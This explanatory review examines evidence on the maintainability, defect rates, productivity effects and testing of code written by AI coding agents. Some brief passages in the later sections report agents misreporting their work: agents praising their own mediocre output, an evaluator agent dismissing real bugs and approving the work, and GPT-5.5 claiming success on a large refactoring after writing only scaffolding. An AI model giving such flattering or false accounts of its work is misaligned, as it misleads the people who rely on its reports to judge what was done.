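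Researchers have to infer the purpose of a change, usually from its commit message, and simple keyword rules do this badly. One set of rules treated "auth" as a sign of security work, so it matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. Another counted a code style cleanup as a repair because the commit message began with "fix".

Such errors can reverse a result. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to AIDev, agents' code had a 32% lower rate of repairs than people's code with keyword labels, but a 37% higher rate with labels from an AI model. Neither difference was statistically significant. After the team used 618 hand-labelled commits to correct for the AI models' mistakes, repairs made up about 24% of changes to both agents' and people's code.

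This does not refute Xia and Miller, who studied other projects and later agents. They labelled changes using rules backed up by an AI model, and their labels agreed very closely with a researcher's on 100 commits. The 49% figure is probably the best single estimate for agents from late 2025 and early 2026, but the measurement needs to be repeated with a second labelling method.

Another approach starts from bug fixes and works backwards to the commits that last touched the faulty lines. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did this for 2,275 agent and 2,275 human pull requests in Python projects, with data up to November 2025. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain a commit that caused a bug, though the differences were mostly small enough to be explained by chance. The team found the bug fixes by keyword, so the same doubts apply.

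*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, uses a cruder test on far more code. For each bug fix by a person, it checks who made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. However, the previous commit may not have caused the bug, agents and people may work in different files, and the test leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

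### Whether agents get easier work

If people give agents the easy jobs, an equal repair rate would make agents look better than they are. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mainly did repetitive, well-defined work. But the table shows that the agents' pull requests were not generally smaller. Its figures come from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which followed AIDev pull requests for 90 days after the merge.

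| Author | Median lines changed | Followed by a reversal within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have reversal rates that differ clearly from people's, and they differ in opposite directions. The count includes any commit that looks like a reversal and touches the pull request's most-changed file, so some of the counted commits undid other work. The differences between agents may also come from what people use them for, because tasks were not assigned at random.

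Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Will It Survive?* by comparing agents with people in the same project and on the same type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Code from the supervised agents still changed at a 23% lower rate, almost the same difference as before, so the type of task does not explain why their code lasts longer. Task difficulty still might, because "bug fix" covers both a spelling mistake and a fault that takes a week to find.

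### Defects that nobody has found yet

Low repair rates could also mean that nobody has noticed the faults. Most of the agents' pull requests in the 2025 data had no recorded human review. Sawada and colleagues also warn that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that some of the code may rarely run in practice.

There is little sign so far that repairs to agents' code catch up later, as they should if the code held many more defects that take a long time to appear. In *Will It Survive?*, agents' and people's lines changed at the same rate for the first two weeks, but after 90 days the agents' lines changed at a 35% lower rate. In Xia and Miller's data, the gap in repairs opened soon after the merge and then stayed roughly constant.

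Some faults, such as security weaknesses, can stay hidden for much longer because the program works normally until someone attacks it. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on each commit and found 1.5 times as many serious warnings per line in agents' code as in human code. Not every warning is a real weakness, but those that are may not yet appear in any count of repairs.

Review before merging may reduce the need for later repair. In the same study, the rate of later change in agents' code relative to human code was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is weak evidence, because the link only just reaches statistical significance and covers changes of every kind, not just repairs. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

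All of these studies are short by the standards of software maintenance. Xia and Miller's lasted thirteen months, and most of the others followed code for less than a year. A bug that appears only rarely, such as an invoicing program getting the due date wrong on 29 February, could have gone unrepaired throughout any of them.

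## Is it harder to build on code that an agent wrote?

Field studies cannot show whether agents' code is harder to build on, because agents and people write different code for different purposes. Experiments can, by keeping the next task the same and varying only who wrote the existing code. In two such experiments, AI agents solved about five percentage points fewer tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code, though the researchers disagree about why. The only large experiment with human maintainers tested code that people had written with AI help, not code that agents had written alone, and found that it was not clearly harder to build on.

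Agent-written code could make the next change harder in two ways. Suppose an agent has added the early-payment discount to the invoicing program, and the next task is to mention the discount in reminder emails. The agent's code might calculate every discount correctly but do so in five separate files, so the next programmer has more to read and edit. Or it might be tidy but wrong for invoices in Danish kroner, so the new emails would quote the wrong amount too. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls hard-to-change code "code debt" and existing errors "inherited test failures", because tests for an earlier task already fail when the next task begins. Cleaner code would reduce code debt, while inherited failures call for better checking.

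### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems), to tell these two problems apart. It contains 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 open-source Python projects. Each change comes with a short instruction and a set of tests that the agent never sees. The researchers replayed the developers' own changes in order and kept a sequence only if the earlier tests still passed at every step, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code is at fault.

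The experiment runs as follows.

1. The agent makes the first change to the project's original code.
2. It attempts the second task twice, once on top of the developers' version of the first change and once on top of its own.
3. It attempts the third task twice in the same way, with either the developers' first two changes or its own two underneath.
4. The researchers run the same hidden tests on both results and compare them.

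Every attempt is a new session, so only the code carries over. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave them 1,996 pairs of attempts at second and third tasks.

The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse, and the loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

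A maintainer also wants the old features to keep working. When all the earlier tests had to pass too, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own, a difference of 14.0 points. The table splits this result by the state of the agent's code at the start of the task.

| Agent's code at the start of the task | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points |
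|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

The whole loss comes from the two-thirds of cases in which the agent's code already failed earlier tests. The success rate in these cases was 1.9%, partly because success required the agent to repair faults that nobody had mentioned, and the repairs were checked by tests it could not see. But the agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases, so the old faults made the new work harder.

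Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage when the agent's code had passed all the earlier tests. In the last row of the table, the best estimate is that agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Counting only the new task's tests, the estimate is 1.1 points worse and the interval reaches 3.8 points worse, so a small penalty from code debt is still possible. These were also the easier tasks, as the success rates from the developers' code show, and badly organised code may matter more on hard ones.

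### How an old fault spoils new work

One failure involves python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs. The first task was to add a function that accepts a diff as text. The developer wrapped the text so that the rest of the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the text into lines with a command that removes the line endings. The library needs those endings, so the hidden tests failed, but the agent had no way of knowing.

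The second task was to let another part of the library accept text. Starting from the developer's code, the agent wrapped the text in the same way as the developer and passed. Starting from its own code, it reused the line-splitting command it had written earlier and failed. Reviewers usually want an agent to follow the codebase's existing approach, but here that approach was wrong.

Code that passes its tests can also break later work. In parse_crontab, a library for schedules, the agent had to make old code run under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 provides. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file. The agent rewrote only the lines in one function that used them, and both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code from later in the project's history relied on the developer's definitions. It crashed when added to the agent's version,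 and eight of ten tests failed on a task unrelated to Python versions. Pan and colleagues present this as a fix that was too narrow. The failure is also partly a product of the experiment, because in a real project whoever wrote the later code would probably have noticed that the names were missing.

### Where the inherited failures come from

Most of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain are probably earlier tasks that the agent never completed, rather than old features that it broke. Averaged over the ten combinations, the agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks began with an existing failure. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In those cases, the problem for the next attempt was a missing feature rather than badly written code.

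Some failures may also reflect a different but valid design. If the hidden tests call a function `from_string` and the agent has named it `parse_text`, the tests fail even if the function works. Missing names, missing attributes or mismatched inputs appeared in 26% of the inherited failures. These mismatches do not explain the whole effect, because agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 percentage points lower (interval 1.0 to 7.7) where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

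The hidden tests make the experiment harsher than ordinary work. In a real project, continuous integration would normally rerun the tests for finished features, and an agent could run them too. A reviewer might also have rejected the faulty first change. SWE-Maintain measures what happens when nobody catches the fault, so the effect should be smaller for a team that checks its agents' work. Stronger models also now exist, and an agent that fails fewer first tasks will leave fewer faults for the next task.

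The experiment may also understate code debt, because most of the projects are tiny. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change altered 17 lines in one file. An agent can read a program of that size in full, so it matters little if the code is badly organised or duplicated. The same experiment on a program of half a million lines might produce a different result.

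### A penalty even when the tests pass

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reported a different result four months earlier, using a method called CodeThread. Patel, Hou and colleagues took tasks from four public benchmarks. Each task consisted of a real codebase and an issue for the agent to resolve. They deleted the contents of certain functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests and did not accidentally resolve the issue. The agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once on the original human code and once on the rewritten code.

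The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent resolved fewer issues on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks spread over several files. Some of the other differences mean little. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark was a difference of two tasks out of 16.

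Totals are more informative. On the 406 tasks where all four models had usable results, GLM solved 39 fewer on agent code than on human code, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number. The average loss was about 5.5 percentage points, almost the same as the 5.6 in SWE-Maintain. It was larger for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does (8.2 points), than for bug fixes (4.1 points).

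The researchers then looked at the cases where an agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other. Changes in how the code handled bad input or errors predicted which version would lead to failure, but four standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length did not. When the agent's rewrite handled bad input or errors differently from the human code, the odds that the human version was the one that led to success were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92).

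In one example, the human-written function rejects a call that passes it two lists, while the agent's version accepts them and builds a result. The existing tests didn't cover this case, so the agent's version passed. The agent addressed the later issue by editing another function, and a test failed because the call succeeded when it should have been rejected.

These differences in behaviour explain only some of the losses. Patel and colleagues used another AI model to trace the failures in 262 cases where the agent's rewrite behaved differently from the human version and only the human version led to success. The model linked 20.6% of the failures to the difference in behaviour and classified 74.4% as unrelated.

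### Why the two experiments disagree

The starting code in CodeThread always passes the existing tests, so by Pan and colleagues' account there should have been no penalty. Several differences between the experiments could explain why there was one.

Some of CodeThread's penalty probably comes from faults that the existing tests missed. A function that accepts input it should reject is incorrect rather than hard to change. Patel and colleagues treat the two versions as functionally equivalent because both pass the tests, but their analysis shows that in many cases they were not equivalent. Counting these cases as inherited failures would bring the two experiments' results closer together, though most of the failures would remain unexplained.

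The later task in CodeThread also involves code that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later developer changes touched a file that an earlier one had touched, and 55 of the 200 later tasks did not depend on the earlier ones. Code debt is less likely to show up when the next change is in different code.

CodeThread's task selection may bias its results against agents. It discards rewrites that already resolve the issue, which removes some cases where the agent's code was better than the original. For GLM and MiniMax, only about half of the 1,377 tasks reached the final comparison. Pan and colleagues also removed rewrites that already resolved the issue, but there were only ten, and removing them hardly changed the result. The models may also have seen the benchmarks' human code and its fixes during training, which would help them on the human version. Pan and colleagues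 raise the same possibility for their own projects, but this advantage should have appeared even where the agent's code passed its tests, and it did not.

Finally, CodeThread tested older models. GPT-5 already showed no overall loss, so the penalty may depend on the model. Neither experiment settles whether correct agent code is harder to extend, but any penalty for the agents of late 2026 is probably a few percentage points on projects like these.

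Across the experiments, common code-quality measures were poor predictors of trouble for the next agent. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and none was clearly linked to failure on the next task. With only 36 such failures, they could have missed a moderate link. Still, the smell counts from scans of real projects may be of little use for predicting whether an agent can make the next change. They could matter more to people, who read code much more slowly than agents do.

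### Regressions over longer sequences

Real projects go through far more than three changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks, each of which required bringing an older version of a Python project up to a later one. The two versions were on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, a second agent edited the code, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times.

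Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. Every company's newer models scored higher overall than its older ones, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The rules barred the second agent from running tests, which coding agents routinely do. There was also no human comparison, and the projects' developers may well have broken some tests over 233 days. It is unclear whether regressions accumulate, since they became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the models but not for the other eight.

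The agents in SWE-CI started with human code, whereas those in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) built programs from scratch and then extended them as the requirements changed. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of the steps, or 28.1% when tests for earlier steps were excluded. So at almost half of the steps where the new features worked, something from an earlier step did not. This fits Pan and colleagues' view that old faults cause much of the damage.

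The agents' code also became more repetitive in about three-quarters of the runs, and the average cost of a step more than doubled between the first and the last. The later steps may have been harder, though, and no people solved the same problems for comparison. Telling the agents to write cleaner code reduced repetition in the first version by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without that instruction.

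### People extending AI-assisted code

Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later changes to agent-written code in public projects, but experiments in which agents build on agents' work leave those people out.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on human maintainers with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 others each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

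The median time for the second phase was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on code written without AI. Times varied so much that the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, running from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' final programs had similar quality scores and test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). Three kinds of code smell differed between the groups. People who extended AI-assisted code more often made an already complex function worse (55% against 31%) and more often introduced an overly complicated condition (18% against 3%). People who extended code written without AI more often overused plain numbers and text as inputs to functions (26% against 8%).

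The experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Only a third of the people assigned to that phase submitted a working solution, and the results leave out everyone who gave up, perhaps because the code was too confusing. Almost half of all participants took breaks, which means that many of the completion times are estimates from memory. The task was also small, and one participant thought the code changes themselves had taken less than five minutes.

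Even a firm result would not apply to code that agents write alone. In the first phase, in late 2024, developers mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person chose what to accept and could correct it. One developer with 30 years' experience compared the assistant to a knowledgeable but lazy colleague "who sometimes gives hacky answers", and kept asking it for better code, where a vibe coder would have merged the hacky answers. Every solution also had to pass a set of acceptance tests before anyone extended it, which ruled out many of the faults that caused the losses in SWE-Maintain.

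No experiment has yet had professional developers extend code that an agent wrote alone. Patel and colleagues considered running one but judged it infeasible because they would have had to recruit so many developers. In the closest study, by Balepur and colleagues, students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to a game they had built earlier. Among students who had written most of their own code, those with stronger web-programming skills did better, but skill made no clear difference among those who had used an agent. The study had 54 students and the relationship was weak overall, so this is only tentative evidence that experience may not make up for having an agent write the code.

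## Does the time saved in writing outlast the added review and upkeep?

Nobody has measured the net time saved over the life of a program, but the evidence shows that a gain in output can last. The gain faded within two months in public projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor, but remained after ten months at a company that pushed its developers to use AI. These output figures leave out much of the added review and upkeep. Code in the public projects became more complex, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company.

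### Who gains and who pays

A team has to weigh the hours AI saves in writing code against extra review, repairs, slower later changes and the cost of the AI. The author saves time immediately, while the extra work falls on reviewers within days and on maintainers for as long as the code is in use.

Suppose junior programmers write most of the changes to the invoicing program and two senior colleagues review them. An agent halves the time it takes to write a change, but reviewing it takes 50% longer because the author can explain less of it. With or without the agent, every merged change needs 15 minutes of upkeep a month. The table shows the team's monthly workload at the end of the first year.

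| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 20 | 40 |
| Hours of writing | 20 × 6 = 120 | 40 × 3 = 120 |
| Hours of review | 20 × 1 = 20 | 40 × 1.5 = 60 |
| Hours of upkeep | 240 × 0.25 = 60 | 480 × 0.25 = 120 |

The juniors work the same hours and get twice as much done. The seniors lose 40 hours a month to extra review, or 100 if they also do the extra upkeep. If the firm can find those extra 100 hours a month, it still saves time, spending 7.5 hours per change instead of 10, but the upkeep keeps growing.

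A team that can't find the extra hours for upkeep has to write less code. The software consultant Shore models such a team in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*. Shore guesses, for illustration, that each month of coding creates ten days of upkeep in the first year and five days in every later year. After three years, the team adopts an agent that doubles its output. The team is back to its old pace in five months if each piece of code now takes twice as long to maintain, and in 19 months if maintenance time per piece stays the same. Shore concludes that code written twice as fast must take half as long to maintain.

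That is too strict, because a team without the agent would have slowed down as well. In the 19-month case, the team with the agent falls behind the other team only after more than three years. By then it has built a much bigger product, and part of its upkeep comes from the product's size. The main scenarios also assume that agents don't speed up maintenance, although Shore mentions that they might.

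### Public projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for these effects in 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. They compared these projects with 1,380 that never adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active beforehand.

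The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If static analysis warnings rise by 50 in a project that adopts Cursor and by 20 in similar projects over the same months, the method attributes the other 30 to Cursor. This removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Their similar trends before adoption make this plausible but don't prove it.

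In the first month, adopters added almost four times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. After the second month, neither measure was clearly above the expected level. But warnings rose by an average of 30% after adoption, a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by an average of 42%, and both increases lasted. Duplication did not clearly change.

Most of the extra warnings came with the extra code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than the growth of the projects could explain.

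The added debt probably did not cause most of the slowdown. The researchers estimate that canceling out Cursor's boost would have taken roughly a fivefold increase in warnings or a threefold increase in complexity. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output did stay higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings, but they may also edit settings more when they are busy.

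A developer might also install Cursor just before starting a large piece of work. That would produce a burst of code and then a lull whatever tool the developer used, and matching projects on past activity can't rule this out. Most projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the data end in August 2025. Many projects in both groups may have used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice.

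*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar design to agents that open their own pull requests. Agents sped up projects that had not used AI before, but brought little gain where developers already had an AI code editor. Complexity rose by about 39% in both groups of projects.

That average may hide big differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal et al., 2026) reanalysed the projects where agents were the first AI tool. Complexity rose by 53% in projects that kept no shared instructions or settings for their AI tools in the codebase, and by 27% in those that did. Both groups got faster. The researchers caution that teams that write such instructions may simply be more disciplined.

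### The load on experienced developers

In the invoicing example, the juniors' speed creates more work for the senior programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) reports something similar in Microsoft's public projects. Its data run from July 2020 to July 2022 and cover the first version of GitHub Copilot, which only suggested code for a person to accept, so they are weak evidence about agents.

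Copilot's first preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C#, before and after the preview. In the supported languages, the amount of code added rose by 17.7%. Developers also made 2.4% more follow-up commits for a given number of pull requests, which the researchers count as rework.

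The most active quarter of contributors made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, though the increase in reviews falls just short of statistical significance. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped newcomers contribute and left experts to check the newcomers' work.

The results do not support the study's title very well. The extra reviewing comes to about ten pull requests a year per person, far too few to explain a 19% drop in commits. The same people also opened no fewer pull requests, so they may have divided their work into fewer commits. People who were unusually busy one year also tend to be less busy the next, whatever tools they use. The published equations do not compare these people with equally busy contributors in the other languages, so they do not separate out that drop.

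Nobody recorded who used Copilot, either, so any other change in Python and JavaScript projects after June 2021 could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and drew on logs of each developer's AI use. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers used Cursor and later Claude Code.

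Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the study measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling in output occurred among AI users and non-users at the same time. It could have come from AI reviewers, tools missing from the logs, or something unrelated to AI.

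The size of the gain is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started using it, estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more because they have more to do.

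People do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to reach the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Much of the added work went to reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped by checking code less closely and letting AI do more of the reviewing.

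| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers therefore lost fewer hours than the invoicing example would imply, but in exchange the company accepted the risk that unread code contains more defects.

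There was no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These checks would miss maintenance problems that develop slowly.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. If they were repairing AI-written code, part of the measured gain is upkeep, because pull requests for those repairs also count as output.

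Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The gain may have lasted longer here than in the Cursor projects because the company kept pressing people to use AI and the models improved. The researchers consider the company close to a best case.

### Whether better models make debt cheaper

If better models make technical debt cheaper to work around or clean up each year, estimates based on past projects will overstate what today's debt will cost. Shapiro (2026) argues in *This is a Time of Technical Deflation* that teams owe work rather than money, and that the price of that work is falling. Graham writes in *Stop worrying about technical debt* that debt now "just lasts until the next model comes out". He has each new frontier model check his company's code for problems that older models missed.

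Agents could make cleaning up code worthwhile much sooner. In Fowler's example, a five-day clean-up that saved two days per feature saved more time than it took only from the third feature on. If an agent could do the clean-up with half a day of human attention, there would be a net saving of human time from the first feature.

Some experienced developers already work this way. Willison, in *AI should help us produce better code*, recommends giving agents simple but slow jobs, such as renaming a concept throughout a program, and no longer tolerating even minor code smells. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer, Steinberger, who spends about 20% of his time on refactoring, all of it done by agents.

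In the economic model of *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), lower building costs justify taking on less technical debt, because a shortcut saves little when doing the job properly also costs little. Lower clean-up costs favour repaying debt earlier.

Direct measurements are scarce. Linkov (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on New and Legacy Codebases*, describes giving the same refactoring task to successive models at Wisedocs, a company that processes medical claims. With OpenAI's o3, the task took three hours of back-and-forth, and the model made ten major mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 needed one correction, and Opus 4.8 more or less succeeded on the first attempt. Linkov estimates that the task would now take about a fifth of the original time.

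Linkov also gave GPT-5.5 a much larger job, which was to redo the company's whole six-month refactoring project that had combined about ten codebases into one. The agent reported success after ten minutes, but it had written only about 2,000 lines of scaffolding, without the main components. These are one company's experiences, but they suggest that clean-up now takes much less effort for well-defined tasks, though not yet for whole systems.

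Linkov reports that some features that used to take months took less than a week after the clean-up. A team that had postponed the clean-up for a year to wait for better models would have spent that year working at the old speed.

Messy code is also harder for agents to work with. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents and found that reviewing them used more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, when the code was in worse condition. The paper also cites a finding by Borg and colleagues that AI breaks code less often when refactoring healthy code, so agents may be least reliable at cleaning up the code that needs it most. Pan and colleagues found that old faults still cause problems for recent models.

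Easier clean-up helps only if teams do it, and GitClear's figures suggest that they now rework old code less. A large refactoring may take an agent an hour, but it adds a pull request for reviewers who are already short of time. Graham concedes that early architectural choices are still hard to change and that neither people nor agents can understand code that gets too tangled.

Forecasts that use older figures share this uncertainty. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and agents, and assumes that the worst level of technical debt slows work by 23%. That figure comes from a survey in which developers reported how much of their time they lost to debt. It may be too high if agents can quickly work around messy code, or too low if nobody understands the program any more.

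Recent industry surveys don't settle the question. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that AI has moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. This may well be true, but Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, paid for the survey. A controlled study that He, Miller and colleagues cite also found that developers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

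### When upkeep matters little

As with throwaway scripts, upkeep hardly matters for a prototype that a team will discard after showing it to customers. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, reach a similar conclusion from economic modelling and interviews with developers and managers. They consider AI-written code relatively safe in new products, where the first version will probably need major changes anyway. They see the most danger when inexperienced developers use AI on old systems, and suggest that companies may do best to avoid using it there.

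The company with the doubling target also gained more in newer code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not explain the larger gain.

If customers start paying for a prototype, the team has to decide whether to maintain its code or replace it. At two earlier companies, Graham later had developers rebuild major parts of the first versions around the features people actually used.

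## How do built-in testers work, and what does a passed test prove?

A built-in tester runs the software that a coding agent has just written and reports failures to the agent, which tries to fix them. A passed test proves that the program gave the expected result in the cases tested. The expected result may be wrong, especially if the tester derived it from faulty code. In an October 2026 experiment on faulty code, generated tests marked the faulty behavior as correct several times as often as they exposed it.

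A good tester should also prevent many of the inherited test failures that made agents' code harder to extend in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

### The testing loop

Suppose a user asks for the early-payment discount in the invoicing program. A coding agent with a built-in tester would handle the request roughly like this.

1. Agree what "done" means. One condition might be that a customer with a 100-euro invoice owes 98 euros on day five.
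2. Generate the code.
3. Run the program with test data.
4. Observe what happens on the screen, in the database and in the error log.
5. Report each condition that failed, with the steps that led to the failure.
6. Revise the code, then repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Stop when every condition holds, or when the time, money or permitted number of attempts runs out.

Nobody checks anything that step 1 leaves out. If the loop stops because the money runs out, the user may receive a program that still fails.

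### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a developer's account of using this kind of loop to build whole applications without human help. Agents tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, so the developer had a separate agent judge it. That agent also tended to be generous, but making it strict was easier than making the first agent critical of its own work.

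The finished design had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner left out technical details, because a mistake in them would spread into everything built on them. A generator then wrote the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and an evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a "sprint contract".

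After the sprint, the evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It also checked the server and the database. It then graded the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed report.

The developer asked both this system and a single agent to build a tool for making retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both cases. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls because the code linking them to the game was broken. The three agents produced a playable game, although the character sank into platforms and got stuck behind a wall. Their version cost more than 20 times as much.

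This comparison does not show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so some of the extra money went into building a bigger program. Each system also built the tool only once.

The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious things. The developer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even then, it missed bugs in features several steps away from the main screen.

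The evaluator became less useful when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The developer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the program only after the generator had finished building it. For tasks that the new model could do reliably by itself, the evaluator was "unnecessary overhead". It still helped with harder tasks. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't record anything.

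An evaluator is therefore worth paying for when a task is near the limit of what the current model can do, and newer models have probably moved that limit again. All of this comes from one developer's impressions of a few builds, and nobody counted the defects with and without the evaluator.

### Interfaces that only look finished

The record button is an example of what Catasta (2025), in *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, calls a "painted door", a part of the interface with nothing working behind it. Catasta works at Replit, whose coding agent is meant for people who can't program. In Replit's internal evaluations, for which Catasta gives no sample size, more than 30% of features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every application had at least one broken feature. Replit's first agent relied on users to find these faults, but users did not want to spend time testing.

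Replit's agent now tests applications itself. According to *App Testing*, a page of Replit's documentation, the agent decides when enough has changed to justify a test. It then opens the application in a browser, clicks through it, enters made-up data and fixes the problems it finds. If it reaches a login page, it may ask the user to take over, and it skips that step if nobody responds within ten minutes. A completed test session can therefore leave parts of the application untested. The feature works only for certain web applications, and Replit charges for the effort involved.

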